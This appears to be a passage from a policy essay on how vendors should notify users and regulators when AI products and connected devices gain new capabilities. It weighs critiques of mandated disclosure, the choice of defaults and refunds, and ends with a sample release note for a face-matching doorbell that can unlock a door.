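The American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that laws requiring disclosure generally fail. They blame the politics that produce these laws, the incentives of the companies that write the disclosures and, above all, people's limited ability to use them. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

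They argue in part that nobody has time to read every disclosure, though each may be reasonable by itself. Their book describes an imaginary person who reads all the disclosures she meets in a day. In *TMI?*, Bubb recounts how she slogs through breakfast and pauses the morning news to read the fine print in a commercial.

Disclosure can also do harm by replacing better protections. If the law lets a doorbell maker add automatic door unlocking as long as it notifies owners, the maker has less reason to make the feature safe, and an owner who missed the notice may be blamed if her home is burgled. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015) urges policymakers to decide which problems need regulation and then ask what kind would help.

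Calo (2012), another law professor, wants lawmakers to study other forms of notice before giving up on it. He concedes that privacy policies do not help consumers protect themselves, but suspects that regulators often choose the wrong form of notice. His summary for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society distinguishes warning people of a risk, notifying them of an event that affects them, and reporting overall figures. A doorbell maker could warn an owner as she connects the camera to her lock, notify her when the camera gains a new ability, and report the camera's error rates publicly each year.

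Calo also proposes "visceral" notice, which people experience instead of reading. His examples include a phone camera that has to make a shutter sound, as Sovern notes. Unlike an email to the owner, this kind of notice could reach the babysitter. If the doorbell lit a small lamp whenever it compared a face with the list, she would at least have a reason to ask what the lamp meant.

The evidence on reading strongly supports Ben-Shahar and Schneider where the disclosure is long and the decision complicated. It doesn't show that a two-line message with an off switch is useless, and the difference between 6% and 50% in the recall figures suggests that how a notice is delivered matters a great deal. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* similarly argues that the two professors ignore many situations where disclosure seems to work. But Calo's ideas were largely proposals, and Waldman (2018)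 warns that design can manipulate people into bad choices just as easily as it can inform them. A notice with a large green "Enable" button above a small grey "Not now", for example, could steer users toward accepting a new capability.

### Too many notices, and too costly

Vendors may replace a model every few weeks. If they announced every change, most people would soon stop looking at the notices, and fewer would see the important ones.

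Vendors should send users messages only about serious new capabilities, such as the ability to record people, spend money or delete files, and list all other changes in a public log. This would remove most of the messages, since very few of the connectors in PromptArmor's survey went from reading data to altering it. A vendor could still misclassify a change, so the log needs enough detail for others to check.

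Small firms can fairly object to the cost of testing. The supplier of a model could test it once and pass the results to every small company that uses it. Each company would then need to test only its own additions. RILA (2014), an association of American retailers, opposed new recall-notice rules partly because customer lists are confidential and retailers might want payment for contacting people on a supplier's behalf. If a product has an app and an account, its maker can usually notify customers without the retailer's list.

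### Secrets, misuse and telling a regulator

Companies can also object that a notice would give away trade secrets. This is mostly unconvincing, because an owner only needs to know what her camera can do and how often it fails, and a competitor could learn both by buying the same camera. The notice can leave out the model's weights and training data.

Secrecy rules can hide facts people need. *Recall Reality* (2024), by the American child-safety charity Kids In Danger, describes 96 requests for the CPSC's records on children's products recalled in 2022. In 23 cases the agency redacted the records under a law that gives manufacturers a say over what it releases, and those recalls were the largest on average. The public could not see how the recall of 2.2 million baby rockers had gone, though it could follow a recall of 84 toy mirrors for 17 months.

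The danger of misuse is more serious. A vendor that announces its chatbot has become much better at explaining how to make poisons alerts the people most likely to abuse that ability. Security flaws offer a rough comparison. Tamanna and colleagues cite an earlier study by Frei in which 78% of exploitation began within a day of a flaw becoming public, while their own participants said they normally waited about a month to install an update.

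Vendors should decide whether to tell users about a new ability based on whether users can protect themselves from it. The translator whose email assistant can now pay invoices can block payments, so the vendor should tell her at once. If a chatbot can now give dangerous advice about poisons, an ordinary user can't stop a stranger from asking for it. The vendor should instead give a regulator a confidential report with the test results and the prompts that reveal the ability, and tell the public about it in general terms once safeguards are in place. The reports that some developers already send to the EU's AI Office partly work this way.

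A regulator can also receive notice of far more changes than the public would tolerate. Only 46% of the cases in the CPSC data led to a recall or recall alert, because some reports fell outside the agency's powers or involved no serious hazard. But a confidential report protects nobody if the regulator does nothing with it, and a company will rarely volunteer to make the report public. A rule could therefore give the regulator a deadline, say 90 days after the report, to publish a summary or give a reason for waiting.

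### What happens when the owner does nothing

Even a good notice will miss many people, so the result for those who never respond matters a great deal.

| Approach | If the owner ignores the message | When it is feasible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice alone | The new ability stays on | Almost always | It protects only people who act |
| Opt-in | The ability stays off | The ability has its own switch | People may click through, or miss a feature they would like |
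| Refusal or reversal | She usually gets the new version | The vendor can keep the old version safe | She may lose security fixes |
| Refund | She keeps the changed product | She paid for the product and can return it | It does not undo harm or protect visitors |

If face matching stays off until owners opt in, the 10,000 owners in the invented example who don't want it will avoid it even if they never see the message, unless they click the wrong button. But if another 10,000 owners would want the feature and respond at the same rates, only 1,080 of them will turn it on. The better default depends on which mistake is worse, and opening a door to a stranger is much more serious than missing a convenient alert. For the same reason, Vizio should have asked permission before it began tracking viewers, instead of using a pop-up to announce tracking that was already running.

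If users cannot turn off a new ability, the vendor can keep the old model available, but it then has to run and secure two versions. Even then, going back to the old version does not retrieve a face scan the company has already shared or money an agent has already spent.

Refusing an update can be dangerous if it also contains security fixes, so vendors should release features and fixes separately where they can. According to research that Mohanty and colleagues review, many people turn off automatic updates after one causes them problems. An unwanted feature could therefore lead an owner to turn off a camera's updates, leaving it open to hackers years later. If a vendor can't separate the fix from the feature, it should at least let owners turn the feature off.

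A refund is most useful when the owner can't turn off or undo an important change. A fair refund could be proportional to the product's remaining life. If a $200 camera should last five years and changes after two, the owner would get $120. Subscribers in the EU may already be able to cancel without charge after a harmful change.

It is less clear that refunds make people respond. Kids In Danger's *New KID Reports Show Urgent Improvements Needed* (2024) recommends full refunds or replacements as a stronger incentive than repairs, and a group of consumer organisations told the CPSC that notification "is rarely enough" without motivation (Public Citizen and others, 2018). But the CPSC's presenter thought that the response to repair offers could mean many people want to keep what they bought, and that people respond well to a choice of remedies. A doorbell owner might also prefer the option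 to turn off a new capability over a refund.

### A model notice

The earlier release note for the doorbell that unlocks the door mentioned only "improvements to familiar faces". A better one would put the new ability in the title, since some people will read nothing else, and describe the error rate in terms an owner can picture. The invented example below takes about 40 seconds to read, well under the 73 seconds that NameDrop's readers spent on its privacy policy. Before sending it, the maker could show it to 50 owners and ask whether the door might open for a stranger. If many said no, the maker would need to rewrite the note.

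> From 3 May, your doorbell camera can unlock your front door when it recognises a face on your list. It compares everyone who comes to the door with that list, including people you have never added, and unlocks the door without asking you if it finds a match. In our tests, it unlocked the door for about 1 stranger in 500. If ten strangers come to your door each week, that is about one mistake a year. It also unlocked the door for about 1 in 40 close relatives of people on the list, and it makes more mistakes in the dark. We have not tested it on children under 12. The feature is off unless you turn it on, and you can turn it off again under Settings > Door. You will get security updates either way. If you turn it on, we ask that you tell the people who live with you or visit often.
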